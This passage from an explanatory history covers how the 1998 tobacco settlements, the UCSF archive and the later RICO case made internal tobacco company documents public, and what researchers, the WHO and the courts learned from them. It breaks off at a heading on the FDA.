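Reynolds gave the first report to Minnesota in 1996 and claimed no privilege or confidentiality for it. The report had to be online by 22 May 1999 under clause (d)(1), which covers everything the companies produced in the attorneys general's lawsuits. It had to stay online until 30 June 2010, and a copy had to go to the attorneys general's association. If British American Tobacco had produced the same report from its own files, nobody would have had to post it.

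Reynolds withheld the second report from Minnesota, claiming it was privileged. Clause (d)(1) did not apply because Reynolds had not produced the report, and clause (f) protected the report as long as the privilege claim stood. The claim might have been weak. Ciresi and colleagues cite a 1985 ruling by a federal court in Delaware that technical data and experiments by a company's own employees are not lawyers' work product, even if the employees sent them to the company's lawyers. But a member of the public could not use the national agreement to test the claim.

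The result would have been much the same if Judge Fitzpatrick had rejected the privilege claim and forced Reynolds to hand over the report in April 1998. Reynolds could have kept claiming privilege and left the report off its website. Clause (b) would not have prevented this, because it applied only to lawsuits by states that signed the national agreement, and Minnesota had its own settlement. The report could still have reached the public through Congress or the Minnesota court.

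The agreement did not require Reynolds to publish the third report when it was finished in 2001. If Reynolds produced it in a smoker's lawsuit on 1 March 2004, without a protective order or a claim of confidentiality, clause (e) required Reynolds to post it online by 15 April. If Reynolds produced it only in a patent dispute, or did not produce it in any lawsuit until July 2010, the agreement did not require Reynolds to post it.

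### The two 1998 settlements compared

The Minnesota and national duties applied at the same time. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Settles Minnesota Lawsuit for $6.6 Billion* gives the main terms of the earlier Minnesota deal, which also required the companies to pay for the two depositories.

| | Minnesota, May 1998 | National agreement, November 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $6.17 billion to the state over the first 25 years, and $469 million to Blue Cross | About $206 billion through 2025, with yearly payments after that |
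| Legal form of the document duty | Consent judgment | Contract with court approval |
| Where the public could read the files | Depositories in Minneapolis and Guildford | Company websites |
| British American Tobacco's files | Open in Guildford | No duty to post them |
| Papers from later lawsuits | To Minneapolis within 30 days | Online within 45 days |
| Index | Basic index at first; detailed indexes only after an appeal that ended in 2000 | Searchable online index with up to 29 extra fields |
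| Privileged papers | About 39,000 documents already handed over; ten categories stayed closed | Company could withhold them; states could go to court over some claims already rejected |
| Duration | Ten years | Until 30 June 2010 |
| Enforcement | State could ask the court for penalties directly | Notice, then a court order, then penalties if the company disobeyed |

The national terms were far more convenient for someone in another state. Minnesota's terms were legally stronger, covered the British files, and added to the privileged papers the state had already won.

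In the national agreement, the companies promised to publish indexes containing much the same kind of identifying information that they fought until 2000 to keep secret in Minnesota.

### Why the companies agreed

The companies mainly wanted to end the states' lawsuits. After the Minnesota settlement, Philip Morris complained that one more state had settled while dozens of other cases remained unresolved. The Los Angeles Times reported that three more states were due to go to trial in 1998. The industry had hired 30 law firms and spent well over $100 million on its defence in Minnesota alone. Including the three earlier state settlements, it had already agreed to pay about $36 billion.

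The national deal cost the companies more, but the cost was predictable. They owed about $12.7 billion in initial payments between 1998 and 2003. Annual payments started at $4.5 billion in 2000 and were to reach $9 billion from 2018, all before adjustments. The amounts rise with inflation and fall when cigarette sales fall. Under the basic formula, if the companies ship 10 per cent fewer cigarettes than in 1997, the annual payment drops by 9.8 per cent. Heidi Heitkamp, who signed the agreement as North Dakota's attorney general, told the state legislature that she had asked Philip Morris for its sales forecasts during the negotiations, and that the company had brought in its controller to explain them.

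In return, the states gave up their civil claims over the companies' past conduct, including their research and their statements about it. They also gave up future claims for the cost of treating smokers. The release covered claims that a state did not yet know it had, so if a document posted in 1999 revealed a previously unknown deception from the 1970s, the state could not sue over it. The release did not cover criminal liability or smokers' own injury claims. The federal government was not a party and kept its claims too.

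Disclosure was a small concession by comparison. The companies already had websites, had copied and numbered millions of pages for the lawsuits, and could withhold whatever they still claimed was privileged. In March 1998, during the Minnesota trial, Fitzpatrick granted the companies' own request to let the public see the 33 million pages in the depositories. Before that, the public could see a document only once it was in evidence. Humphrey welcomed the ruling, although he had earlier called the request a public relations ploy, as the Los Angeles Times' *Minnesota Ordered to Make Public 33 Million Pages of Tobacco Data* (1998) reported.

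### Whether the states gave up too much

The states may therefore have traded away their leverage for documents that were largely public already. More than forty states had claims against the industry, and the companies badly wanted to end them. The states could have demanded an outside review of every privilege claim, the papers on marketing to young people that had stayed closed in Minnesota, or regular publication of new research. They got none of these, and after releasing their claims they had little left to bargain with.

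Documents in the Minneapolis warehouse were available only to people who could travel there and knew which box to ask for. The national agreement put the same papers online for anyone to read, and the states' copies made it hard for the companies to withdraw them. The agreement also added material that the Minnesota depository might never have received, such as the Tobacco Institute's files. *Open doorway to truth* puts the eventual release under the two settlements at about 70 million pages and nearly 20,000 other items, roughly twice what the depositories held in 1999. Some of those pages are probably duplicates, since the companies produced the same papers in many lawsuits.

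This reply is convincing for documents the companies had stopped trying to keep secret, but much weaker for those they were still withholding. By September 1998, a state that wanted a privileged study needed a ruling, or at least a recommendation, against the company's claim of privilege, and most of the states had not taken their cases far enough to get one. The agreement made the results of past discovery much easier to use, but it did little to replace the discovery those states gave up when they settled.

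## From 1998: the online archive and what researchers learned from it

The settlement put the tobacco companies' documents online, but for several years they were hard to search. Each manufacturer and industry body ran its own website with its own search rules, so a researcher had to repeat every search on each site. The companies' indexers had also copied titles exactly, mistakes included. In the Philip Morris index at the Minneapolis depository, a search for "cigarette" returned 70,284 documents but missed others indexed under more than 125 other words, such as "cigarets" and "cicaret". A memo about California might appear under "Cal", "CA" or "Calif", or only under the name of a ballot measure.

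Page images downloaded slowly, and some users complained that files had disappeared from the company sites. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) merged the companies' basic indexes so that people could search them together, according to its *About Tobacco Industry Documents*. But to read a document, users still had to go to the company's site or pay the depository for a copy.

The websites were still an improvement on the Minneapolis warehouse. When researchers ran the same searches in both places, they found 62 important documents only online and four only in the warehouse. The larger problem was that the companies ran the sites and could close them in 2010.

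### A library outside the companies' control

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had already published tobacco papers against a company's wishes. In 1994 someone sent a set of the leaked Brown & Williamson documents to Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine there, and he gave them to the university library. The company sued to get them back and lost, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's history of the collection. The library then put the papers on its website.

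In 2002 the library opened a much larger archive, now called Truth Tobacco Industry Documents. It started with 40 million pages from the copies that the companies had to give the National Association of Attorneys General, and the library has since added new files from the company websites. In 2004 the library added optical character recognition, which turns an image of a page into searchable text, so researchers no longer had to rely on titles and indexes alone. The software still misses a good deal of handwriting, including notes in the margin, which can matter more than the typed page.

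Much of the archive's money came indirectly from the industry. The American Legacy Foundation (now Truth Initiative), which the 1998 settlement created and funded, made the first large gift in 2001. In 2011 the companies agreed to pay another $6.25 million to improve free online access, under an order in the federal racketeering case. UCSF (2011) reported that the archive then held 13.7 million documents and 79 million pages.

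The British files were harder to obtain. British American Tobacco had to let the public into the Guildford depository, but it refused to supply documents electronically and sometimes took a year or more to fill a request for photocopies. UCSF's *Millions of secret British tobacco industry documents to be released* (2004) describes findings, just published in the *Lancet* by Mayo Clinic researchers, that the company monitored visitors' searches, reported them to its lawyers, rated the sensitivity of the documents they requested, and had altered some documents. Ravven's *Long-concealed British tobacco industry documents released online* (2004) reported that nearly 200 files had gone missing from the depository.

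Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine had started ordering copies in 2000 and eventually requested most of the collection, for which the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, gave them £1 million. The Flight Attendant Medical Research Institute gave UCSF about $1 million to put the copies online. That institute was also created by a tobacco settlement, this one with flight attendants who had breathed smoke in aircraft cabins. The first million pages appeared in October 2004, and the project saved more than 1.6 million documents, by the UCSF Industry Documents Library's count. British American Tobacco closed the Guildford depository in October 2015 and moved the papers to long-term storage, according to Tobacco in Australia. The Minneapolis depository closed to the public in August 2021.

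By 2026 the tobacco archive held 20 million documents (Glantz, *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public*). In February 2026, *UCSF makes 60,000 more Juul documents public* (Glantz) reported that about 4.9 million came from the e-cigarette maker Juul. The remaining documents, roughly 15 million, came mostly from the cigarette companies. *UCSF adds 117k Juul documents to Truth Tobacco documents Library* (Glantz) gave an earlier count of 17.6 million documents, or 102.5 million pages, when the Juul collection was about half its present size. The tobacco papers are now part of a wider library that also covers opioids, food, chemicals and fossil fuels.

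### How a researcher searches it

Nobody can read 100 million pages, so researchers use what they call a snowball search. *Use of a Critical Constructivist, Community-Engaged Approach to Understand Commercial Determinants* describes the current practice. A researcher starts with a few obvious words, reads the first 50 to 350 results, and notes the names, projects, products and dates that come up. These become the next search terms.

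The second round of searching often matters more than the first because companies used code names. Brown & Williamson staff called menthol "Kintolly", "Tolkin", "Harpat", "Polar Bear" and "Cenmap". According to a 1974 British American Tobacco memo about a toxicology consultant, invoices were to leave out the word "menthol" and refer only to toxicity studies. Someone who searched only for "menthol" would miss many of these papers, but would find them by searching again with a code name learned from one document.

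Each page also carries a Bates number, a serial number that lawyers stamp on documents when they hand them over. Pages with consecutive numbers often come from the same original file. A researcher who reads the pages on either side of a memo may find the letter it answered, an earlier draft or the budget for the experiment it proposed.

The search engine's relevance ranking counts how often a term appears relative to the document's length, which favours a one-page memo over a long laboratory report. The results also contain many duplicates. One search for menthol and the surname of a Philip Morris employee returned 2,798 documents, of which at least 647 were copies. Researchers usually discard the copies, at the risk of losing one on which an executive has written a comment. Ideally they continue until different searches keep returning the same documents, but they may have to stop sooner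 if they have a deadline.

The next step is to check the documents against other sources, as Lee and Collin did in a study of British American Tobacco in China, which *The “Ultimate Prize” for Big Tobacco* summarises. They compared the company's internal sales figures with official figures for legal imports and with the imports that cigarette makers had reported. The company had sold far more than those imports could account for, though neither set of numbers would have looked unusual alone. Its papers called the extra sales "transit" trade, a code word for smuggled cigarettes.

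### Project MIX: 333 additives

*The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered* (Wertz, Kyriss and colleagues, 2011) is the most thorough published recheck of a company's science. In 1997, as it prepared for federal regulation, Philip Morris began testing 333 cigarette additives under the name Project MIX. In four papers published in 2002, the company concluded that the additives did not meaningfully affect the toxicity of cigarettes. It also cited the work in papers defending the use of menthol, cocoa, licorice and other ingredients.

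Wertz and colleagues first searched for "ingredients", "additives" and "toxicity", which returned thousands of documents. From these they learned the project's name. They eventually read about 500 documents closely, some of them in German because a Philip Morris laboratory in Germany had done the tests.

The laboratory had compared a plain tobacco cigarette with cigarettes containing three overlapping groups of additives, each at a low and a high dose. It measured 51 substances in the smoke. The cigarettes with additives gave off 13 to 28 per cent more total particulate matter, the solid and liquid particles in smoke, roughly what smokers call tar. Philip Morris then based its published conclusions on the amount of each poison per milligram of particulate matter rather than per cigarette.

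This choice can make an increase look like a decrease. Suppose an additive raises the particulate matter in a cigarette's smoke from 10 to 12 milligrams and the formaldehyde from 50 to 55 micrograms. The smoker gets 10 per cent more formaldehyde from each cigarette. But the formaldehyde per milligram of particulate matter has fallen from 5 micrograms to about 4.6, so a chart of that ratio shows an improvement.

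Counting each additive group separately, Wertz and colleagues found seven cases in the company's version where a substance rose by 20 per cent or more. They found 18 when they measured substances per cigarette and 23 when they measured them per milligram of nicotine. They think nicotine is the better basis because smokers adjust their smoking to get the nicotine they want.

A careful reader could have done much of this arithmetic without the archive, because the company had printed a table of results per cigarette. Vleeming and colleagues had already objected to its method in a letter to the journal. The archive showed the order of events. The original plan, from January 1998, called for results per cigarette. A laboratory scientist then told Philip Morris that the test cigarettes produced about 10 per cent more particulate matter and 20 per cent more acrolein, a lung irritant. He added that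 the acrolein difference was not relevant once one allowed for the particulate matter. Eight months after his report, the laboratory changed the plan "at the request of the client".

In its published work, Philip Morris said it used its method to match the project's animal tests and because smokers choose cigarettes by tar and taste. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the timing, since the method was changed after the company had the unfavourable results. But Wertz and colleagues found no document that records the real motive.

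They also found two internal reports from 1999 with measurements of ammonia in the smoke. Some of the additive groups had raised ammonia significantly, but the published papers left it out.

Wertz and colleagues' reanalysis of the rat experiments is weaker. Philip Morris had usually put nine rats in each group and reported 26 statistically significant differences. Wertz and colleagues kept the published averages, recalculated as if each group had contained 50 rats, and got 194. But averages from nine rats vary a good deal by chance, and treating them as averages from 50 makes some of that variation look like a real effect. If an additive did nothing, about 40 per cent of simple comparisons between two groups would come out as significant this way. Their correction for multiple comparisons would lower that share but does not fix the problem. They are right, however, that nine rats were too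 few. In a study comparing secondhand smoke with diesel exhaust, Philip Morris had used 99 rats of each sex per group and exposed them for two years instead of 90 days.

"The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives" goes too far in suggesting that regulators could use Philip Morris's data to ban all 333 additives. The laboratory tested one mixture of 177 additives and another of 277, so the results cannot show which ingredient caused an increase in toxins.

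The archive also contains the company's account of how it got the papers published. The project's leader told colleagues that publication was "an inside job. We went to a journal whose editor knew us." The editor had sat on scientific advisory boards for Philip Morris and for the Council for Tobacco Research.

*The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* combines documents and data in a similar way. The 16 Cities Study, which the industry had backed, measured nonsmokers' exposure to tobacco smoke. The paper used about 500 internal documents to trace the industry's part in the study, then regrouped the study's figures by whether the places concerned allowed smoking. This led to different conclusions from those the industry and its consultants had reported.

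### Secondhand smoke tests in Cologne

Philip Morris published its measurements from Project MIX, and the dispute is about what it did with them. By contrast, it did not disclose the experiments on secondhand smoke that it ran at the Cologne laboratory, which had figured in the Minnesota case. Diethelm and colleagues described those experiments in the *Lancet* in 2005, and *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* reports the details.

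The laboratory compared how rats reacted to mainstream smoke, which the smoker draws through the cigarette, and sidestream smoke, which comes off the burning tip and makes up most of what other people in the room breathe. After a day's exposure, all the rats were exhausted. Those that had breathed mainstream smoke recovered by the next morning, but the sidestream rats still had shaggy fur and made "whistling and rattling sounds" when they breathed. They also had more severe damage to the lining of the nose. The laboratory estimated that mainstream smoke would need three times the particle concentration to produce similar reactions.

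Ragnar Rylander, a professor and longstanding paid consultant to Philip Morris, discussed the results in a letter to Thomas Osdene, the research director whose note about Cologne had come out in Minnesota. The letter connects the experiments to a senior scientist at headquarters. Without it, the company could have said the results never left Germany.

These tests gave outside scientists new evidence about the smoke itself as well as the company's conduct. *Sidestream cigarette smoke effects on cardiovascular responses in conscious rats*, a paper from an independent laboratory, cites the secret Philip Morris work as one reason for using sidestream smoke in its own experiments. According to the paper, fresh sidestream smoke is two to six times as toxic per gram as mainstream smoke, depending on the effect measured. That ratio does not measure the risk to a person sitting near a smoker, because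 the smoke is far more dilute by the time it reaches them.

### Ammonia and nicotine

In the Minnesota case, Reynolds's files showed that the company believed Philip Morris had deliberately made the nicotine in Marlboro act faster. The archive let researchers compare that belief with Philip Morris's own papers.

Philip Morris turned to ammonia while trying to make a sturdier tobacco sheet, a material reconstituted from tobacco, according to internal documents cited in *Method for the Determination of Ammonia in Mainstream Cigarette Smoke*. *From Tobacco Cigarettes to Electronic Cigarettes* reports that in the early 1960s the company tested how the treated sheet affected Marlboro and discovered that free nicotine, which acts fast, vaporises more easily than bound nicotine. On this account, Philip Morris found the effect by accident and then used it to develop cigarettes with less tar and nicotine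 that still gave a nicotine kick.

Whether ammonia made Marlboro more addictive is a separate question. *Spectrophotometric determination of ammonia levels in tobacco fillers* describes a later experiment in which people smoked cigarettes with different amounts of ammonia in the tobacco. The level of nicotine in their blood did not differ between cigarettes. None of the cigarettes had a very low level of ammonia, so the experiment could not rule out an effect from adding the first small amount. The documents are good evidence of what the companies believed and tried to do, but much poorer evidence that their efforts worked, because a company can be wrong about its own product.

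### Menthol and young smokers

*Marketing of menthol cigarettes and consumer perceptions* summarises what Kreslake and colleagues found when they used internal documents to study how the companies adjusted menthol. Between 2000 and 2007, companies introduced two new brands with low menthol levels, lowered the level in two existing brands and raised it in one. A chemist could have measured most of these changes, but the documents also showed why the companies made them. Kreslake and colleagues concluded that the industry had introduced new menthol brands to gain market share, "particularly among adolescents and young adults".

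Earlier company papers are blunter. *Menthol cigarettes and the public health standard* quotes one explaining that menthol brands were thought to be "good starter products" because menthol hides some of the tobacco taste and new smokers already know it from candy. Another, on Newport's success, contains the line "the base of our business is the high school student".

The Newport line is a good test of the complaint that researchers quote documents out of context. Just before it, the writer mentions a "profile taken locally", so the memo describes what someone saw in one area. It does not prove that the company had measured its customers nationally and reached the same conclusion. The line is still damaging when read with the paper on starter products and the later changes in menthol levels, but it should not be the only evidence for the argument.

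The documents also cannot show how many teenagers took up smoking because of menthol. *Marketing of menthol cigarettes and consumer perceptions* found that most of the outside research relied on surveys taken at a single point in time. Such surveys can show that young smokers use menthol more, but not that menthol made them start.

### Filters and machine-measured tar

For decades, governments and companies measured tar with machines that smoked every cigarette the same way, but people do not smoke like that. Many filters have a ring of tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke, so the machines record less tar. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* explains that smokers compensate, often without noticing, to get the nicotine they are used to.

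*Illusion of filtration* uses company documents about cigarette design to question the related belief that filters make smoking safer. Several large health studies since the 1960s had found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered cigarettes, but they had not accounted for other differences in design, including the amount of tobacco in the cigarette. If a filtered cigarette also contains less tobacco, researchers may attribute to the filter a benefit that comes from burning less tobacco.

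The internal papers are useful here even though they do not settle the health question. The companies knew how they had changed their cigarettes, but outside scientists did not always know which changes to account for. With the design records, scientists can go back to the older studies and see what the comparisons left out.

### How much researchers have published

The library keeps a bibliography of work that draws on its documents. *Over 10,000 Formerly Confidential RJR Documents Posted* (UCSF Industry Documents Library, 2017) gives the last separate count for tobacco, 966 publications and papers that used the tobacco documents as a primary source. The total for all industries reached 1,209 by the end of 2024 (UCSF Industry Documents Library, *2024 in Review*, 2024). It grew by 12 in 2021, 27 in 2022 and 33 in 2024. Tasker's *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review* reports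 another 20 academic articles in 2025.

Most of this work is about tobacco. The figures measure how much people have used the archive, not how good the work is. The list includes online posts as well as journal articles.

### Missing files and the case against document research

The archive contains the documents that lawyers requested and obtained, so it is not a representative sample of what the companies wrote. The CDC's early online collection included about 7,000 British American Tobacco documents that Minnesota's lawyers had chosen from several million at Guildford. The lawyers picked few papers on marketing to Hispanic and African American smokers because Minnesota had relatively few such residents. A researcher who judged the company's priorities from that collection would have wrongly concluded that it had little interest in these smokers.

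Copying the rest of Guildford filled that gap, but it could not supply files that no court had required anyone to produce. *"Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda" in China* had little from British American Tobacco's Chinese subsidiary because nobody had sued it in the cases that produced the documents. *A major lobbying effort to change and unify the excise structure*, a study of Central America, had the same problem, but argues that subsidiaries wrote to headquarters constantly and that the letters in London are enough to reconstruct the company's strategy in many areas. This approach works for lobbying and pricing but less well for local surveys or experiments, because headquarters may have received only summaries of them.

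Some gaps in the archive close as the library adds documents. Between September and December 2017, it posted roughly 60,000 tobacco documents, most of them formerly confidential. A researcher who found nothing on a subject in 2010 might find something now, so it is risky to conclude from a missing record that a company did not do a piece of research.

Destroyed files cannot be recovered, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a company discarded them for ordinary reasons or to hide them. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, which analysed about 1,000 documents on the industry's international lobbying groups, says its findings probably understate the extent of the activity because the companies had a history of destroying documents. This is reasonable for deliberate destruction, because a company has little reason to shred papers that help it. But routine clear-outs may also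 remove the memo in which a manager rejected a bad idea, which could lead researchers to mistake the proposal for company policy.

The snowball method carries a further risk, because researchers keep searching until a coherent story emerges and then quote the documents that illustrate it best. Most of them work in tobacco control and expect to find misconduct. Glantz, who helped start the archive, also co-wrote the Project MIX study. Researchers have tried to guard against this risk by recording their search terms, reading neighbouring files and comparing the documents with advertisements, official statistics and published science. They also work in the open, so anyone, including a tobacco company with its complete files, can repeat the search and produce a document that changes the conclusion.

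Even with these precautions, a memo about what an executive hoped to achieve does not show what happened afterwards, so researchers need separate evidence of the outcome. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of* concedes that the written record cannot prove that the companies' presentations changed the scientific review they were trying to influence. The rat experiments and smoke measurements are easier to check because other laboratories can repeat them.

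## 2000 to 2022: how courts and regulators used the documents, and the order that extended disclosure

Researchers could use the archive to show what the tobacco companies had known and planned, but they had no power over the companies. Several governments and courts, which did have that power, relied on the same documents.

### The World Health Organization's inquiry

In the summer of 1999, Gro Harlem Brundtland, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), received an internal report that the newly released papers contained evidence of efforts to block the agency's work on tobacco. She asked four outside experts to investigate, including David Kessler, a former commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They read papers that American lawsuits had made public from six cigarette makers, the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, and interviewed a few people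 who could help explain them. WHO published their findings in July 2000 as *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities*.

The companies' papers include plans to "Attack W.H.O." and to use an association of tobacco growers as a "front for our third world lobby activities at WHO". Companies paid consultants who were also working for the WHO. They lobbied delegates from developing countries, arguing that tobacco control was a rich-country agenda, and pressed the UN's food and agriculture agency to defend tobacco's economic importance. They also secretly monitored WHO meetings and obtained confidential documents.

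One of the experts' case studies covers research on secondhand smoke and lung cancer by the WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer. The companies used outside scientists to contact the investigators and find out how they would analyse the data. When the results came out in 1998, the experts say, the companies misrepresented them to the press. An industry statement in NNBW's *U.N. study denounces tobacco industry campaign against smoking curbs* said the study had "quite simply failed to demonstrate any statistically significant increase" in nonsmokers' risk. This was literally true, because the study estimated that living with a smoker raised the risk of lung cancer by 16 per cent, with a margin of error running from a 7 per cent decrease to a 44 per cent increase. A result this imprecise can't prove harm by itself, but it isn't evidence of safety either.

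David Davies, a Philip Morris vice-president, admitted in Swissinfo's *WHO takes on tobacco firms in battle against smoking* that the company had probably been too aggressive, but he denied that the documents showed it had obstructed the WHO. The experts' evidence is weaker on this point. They wrote that some of the strategies had worked and others had not, and that in some cases they could not tell. They still thought it reasonable to believe that the campaign had done significant harm, but they could not quantify it.

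### What passed into the tobacco treaty

Governments began negotiating the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control three months after the report appeared and adopted the treaty in 2003. Roberta Walburn, who had led much of the document work in Minnesota, helped draft it. By 2021, 181 countries had ratified it, but the United States had not, according to Carrier's *One final look inside the archive that exposed Big Tobacco* (2021).

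Article 5.3 of the treaty requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". In 2008 the member countries adopted guidelines for doing this, which advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary, to make those meetings public and to refuse partnerships with the companies. The guidelines also recommend that governments require companies to report on their lobbying, marketing and political contributions.

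The guidelines open by quoting a 2001 resolution of the WHO's members, which cites the experts' findings, so this part of the treaty system is based on the documents. Without the internal papers, governments would have had little proof of the hidden consultants and front groups, although the companies' lobbying was well known. The treaty's provisions on taxes, advertising and smoke-free places are based mainly on research into whether those measures work. Article 5.3 does not give the public a right to see a company's laboratory studies.

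### Internal research as proof of fraud

In 1999 the US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two industry bodies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law written mainly to fight organised crime. RICO makes it illegal to conduct an enterprise's affairs through a pattern of certain crimes. The government identified 148 such crimes, all mail or wire fraud, which means using the post, telephone or broadcasting to carry out a scheme to deceive. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury in a nine-month trial that began in September 2004 and included almost 14,000 exhibits.

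To prove fraud, the government had to show that the companies meant to deceive people, not just that their statements were wrong. Internal research was the best evidence of what the companies knew when they made those statements. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the main appeal ruling, describes this evidence for "light" cigarettes. By the early 1970s, company documents recorded that smokers of low-tar brands took in more tar as they compensated for the missing nicotine. The evidence suggested that for some time the companies understood this better than regulators or public health experts did, while promoting the brands to smokers worried about their health.

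The government made the same kind of comparison for lung cancer, addiction and secondhand smoke. On secondhand smoke, it also used documents showing that the companies were afraid to do their own studies in case the results were unfavourable. Instead, they jointly set up the Center for Indoor Air Research to fund studies that would look independent.

Kessler ruled for the government on 17 August 2006, in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages with 4,088 findings of fact. She found that the companies had lied about disease, addiction, nicotine, light cigarettes, secondhand smoke and marketing to young people, and had suppressed research to avoid liability. But she found that the government had not proved that they deliberately kept less hazardous cigarettes off the market. The fraud concerning young people was the companies' denial that they marketed to them, rather than the marketing itself.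 The government's RICO case depended on deception, so a company that sold a dangerous product without lying about it would not have broken this law.

Sharon Eubanks, who led the government's legal team, told Carrier that the case "never would have happened if we didn't have those documents". She is not a neutral witness, but the judgment supports her. Outside scientists could prove that cigarettes cause cancer, but the government needed the companies' documents to prove what executives believed when they denied it.

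The case also produced evidence that disclosure cannot recover documents a company has destroyed. In 2004 Kessler found that eleven senior people at Philip Morris had violated her order to preserve documents. She barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Philip Morris*.

### The "prevent and restrain" test

Under RICO, a judge in a government civil suit may issue orders only to "prevent and restrain" future violations. Although the government had won the case, Kessler could not order a remedy simply because it would help smokers. She first had to decide whether the companies were likely to commit fraud again.

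Kessler rejected the companies' argument that the 1998 national agreement already restrained them. She found that they had not fully complied with it, that some of its terms were expiring, and that the states could not vigorously enforce all of it. The agreement also did not cover British American Tobacco or Philip Morris's parent company, Altria.

The evidence included what happened to the Center for Indoor Air Research, which the agreement had required the companies to close. Around the time of the settlement, Lorillard's chief lawyer wrote to the other companies about "the plan to reinstate CIAR". In 2000 Philip Morris started a research programme with the old centre's offices, telephone numbers and board, and many of its staff.

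Most of what the government wanted failed the second half of the test. During the trial, the appeals court ruled out the government's largest claim, for $280 billion of past profits, because giving up old profits punishes past conduct. Kessler later refused to make the companies pay for a national programme to help people quit, because future sales to smokers deceived decades ago would result from the old fraud rather than a new one.

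The government also proposed that the companies cut youth smoking by 6 per cent a year for seven years or pay $3,000 for each young smoker above the target. Kessler rejected this too, partly because the companies could not control the result. Health groups that had joined the case argued on appeal that a smaller market would give the companies less reason to lie. The appeals court answered that this reasoning would justify anything that hurt a defendant.

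Corrective statements passed the test because a company that has to tell the public that smoking is addictive will find it harder to say the opposite in its advertising. Publishing documents has a similar effect. An executive takes a greater risk in denying a study's findings if the study may soon be online. But this argument depends on the documents being recent, since a memo from 1972 cannot expose a false statement about a product that went on sale in 2006.

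The government asked Kessler to order the companies to publish all "health and safety risk information" in their files. She refused, and she also declined to appoint the monitor the government had proposed, because the job would have given judicial powers to someone who was not a judge. Even after a nine-month trial and a finding of decades of fraud, the public got no general right to see research that had not been produced in a lawsuit.

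### What Kessler ordered the companies to publish

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* kept the 1998 settlement's document websites and fixed several of their weaknesses. The companies had to add everything they had produced to the government in the case, along with anything they produced in later American lawsuits or administrative proceedings about health, addiction, marketing, low-tar cigarettes or research on less hazardous ones. They also had to post transcripts of their employees' sworn testimony. The usual deadline was 45 days.

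The largest improvement concerned documents the public still could not read. Each site had to include an index of them, with the author, date and recipients. For privileged documents, the company had to explain its claim of privilege in enough detail for an opponent to challenge it, and state whether a court had ever rejected that claim. The companies also had to reconsider their trade secret claims every three years, since commercial information usually loses its value with age.

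Kessler also narrowed the 1998 exemption for privileged papers. A company had to publish any document she had ordered it to produce in the case, even if it still claimed the document was privileged. But it could withhold a document if no judge had ruled on the privilege claim. A protective order from another case could also keep a document secret.

The companies had to give the government detailed marketing data for ten years, but the data was confidential. They later disputed how much of it the order covered, as Justia's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2012) describes.

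Under the original order, the companies' duty to disclose documents ended on 1 September 2016. Kessler had meant it to last 15 years, so she corrected the date to 1 September 2021 about a month after the judgment, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al* (2006).

### Appeals and the attempt to close the depository

The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, but the companies' older duties to publish documents were due to expire in Minnesota in 2008 and nationally in June 2010. *Transparency as a remedy against racketeering* (Muggli, Crystal and Klausner, 2014) reports that the government and the health groups got the companies to promise to keep publishing until the appeals ended. The account is detailed, but Monique Muggli and Kim Klausner had a stake in the subject. Muggli worked for an anti-smoking group and had researched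 the documents for the WHO, and Klausner worked at the university that runs the archive.

In May 2009 the appeals court upheld the fraud findings against the manufacturers and most of the remedies. The judges remarked that they might not have reached all of Kessler's conclusions, but they found enough evidence for them. They dismissed the case against the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, which no longer existed in any useful sense, and sent four points back to her:

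- whether the order should cover Brown & Williamson's successor, a holding company
- which of the companies' subsidiaries it should cover
- how to exempt foreign activities from the ban on words such as "light"
- how to protect shopkeepers, whom nobody had consulted, from the cost of displaying corrective statements

None of these changed the document duties. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010, just before the national agreement's duties expired. In 2011 Kessler ruled that RICO did not apply to British American Tobacco, so the company never had to build the website she had ordered. The companies then argued that a new federal tobacco law had removed any likelihood of further fraud. The appeals court rejected that argument in 2012, according to ASH, an anti-smoking group.

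In March 2011 the companies asked Kessler to let them close the Minnesota depository. They said it cost them $1 million a year, hardly anyone used it, and the same documents were online. Staff at UCSF compared the depository's index with those of the company websites and found that more than 100,000 documents were missing online. The companies withdrew their request and posted the missing documents.

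The dispute also drew attention to a locked room at the depository, which held papers the companies had removed from public view. The 1998 Minnesota settlement let them remove papers they thought they had produced by mistake or considered privileged or confidential. Kessler ordered the companies to list what they had removed. The total was more than 3,000 documents, and by 2014 the government and the health groups had recovered over 2,300 of them. Both problems were found only because there was a second copy outside the companies' control and someone had time to compare it with the first.

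Later in 2011, the companies settled a dispute about indexing. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Consent Order* (2011) excused Philip Morris and Reynolds from recording every person, organisation and brand that a document mentioned. In return, they paid UCSF to improve its archive. They also had to post searchable text and list new documents within 14 days of producing them, so that outsiders could see which documents were coming. The order limited the personal details that a company could black out, allowing it to hide the name of an employee disciplined for lateness but not of one disciplined for marketing to young people.

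These rules made the published documents easier to use, but the companies were still withholding most of their recent documents. Muggli and colleagues counted 328,000 documents dated between 2004 and 2013, and the companies had marked 198,705, about 61 per cent, as privileged or confidential. They add that the companies had adopted policies to limit what employees put in writing. The policies were a response to years of lawsuits and were meant to leave less evidence.

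### The Food and Drug Administration

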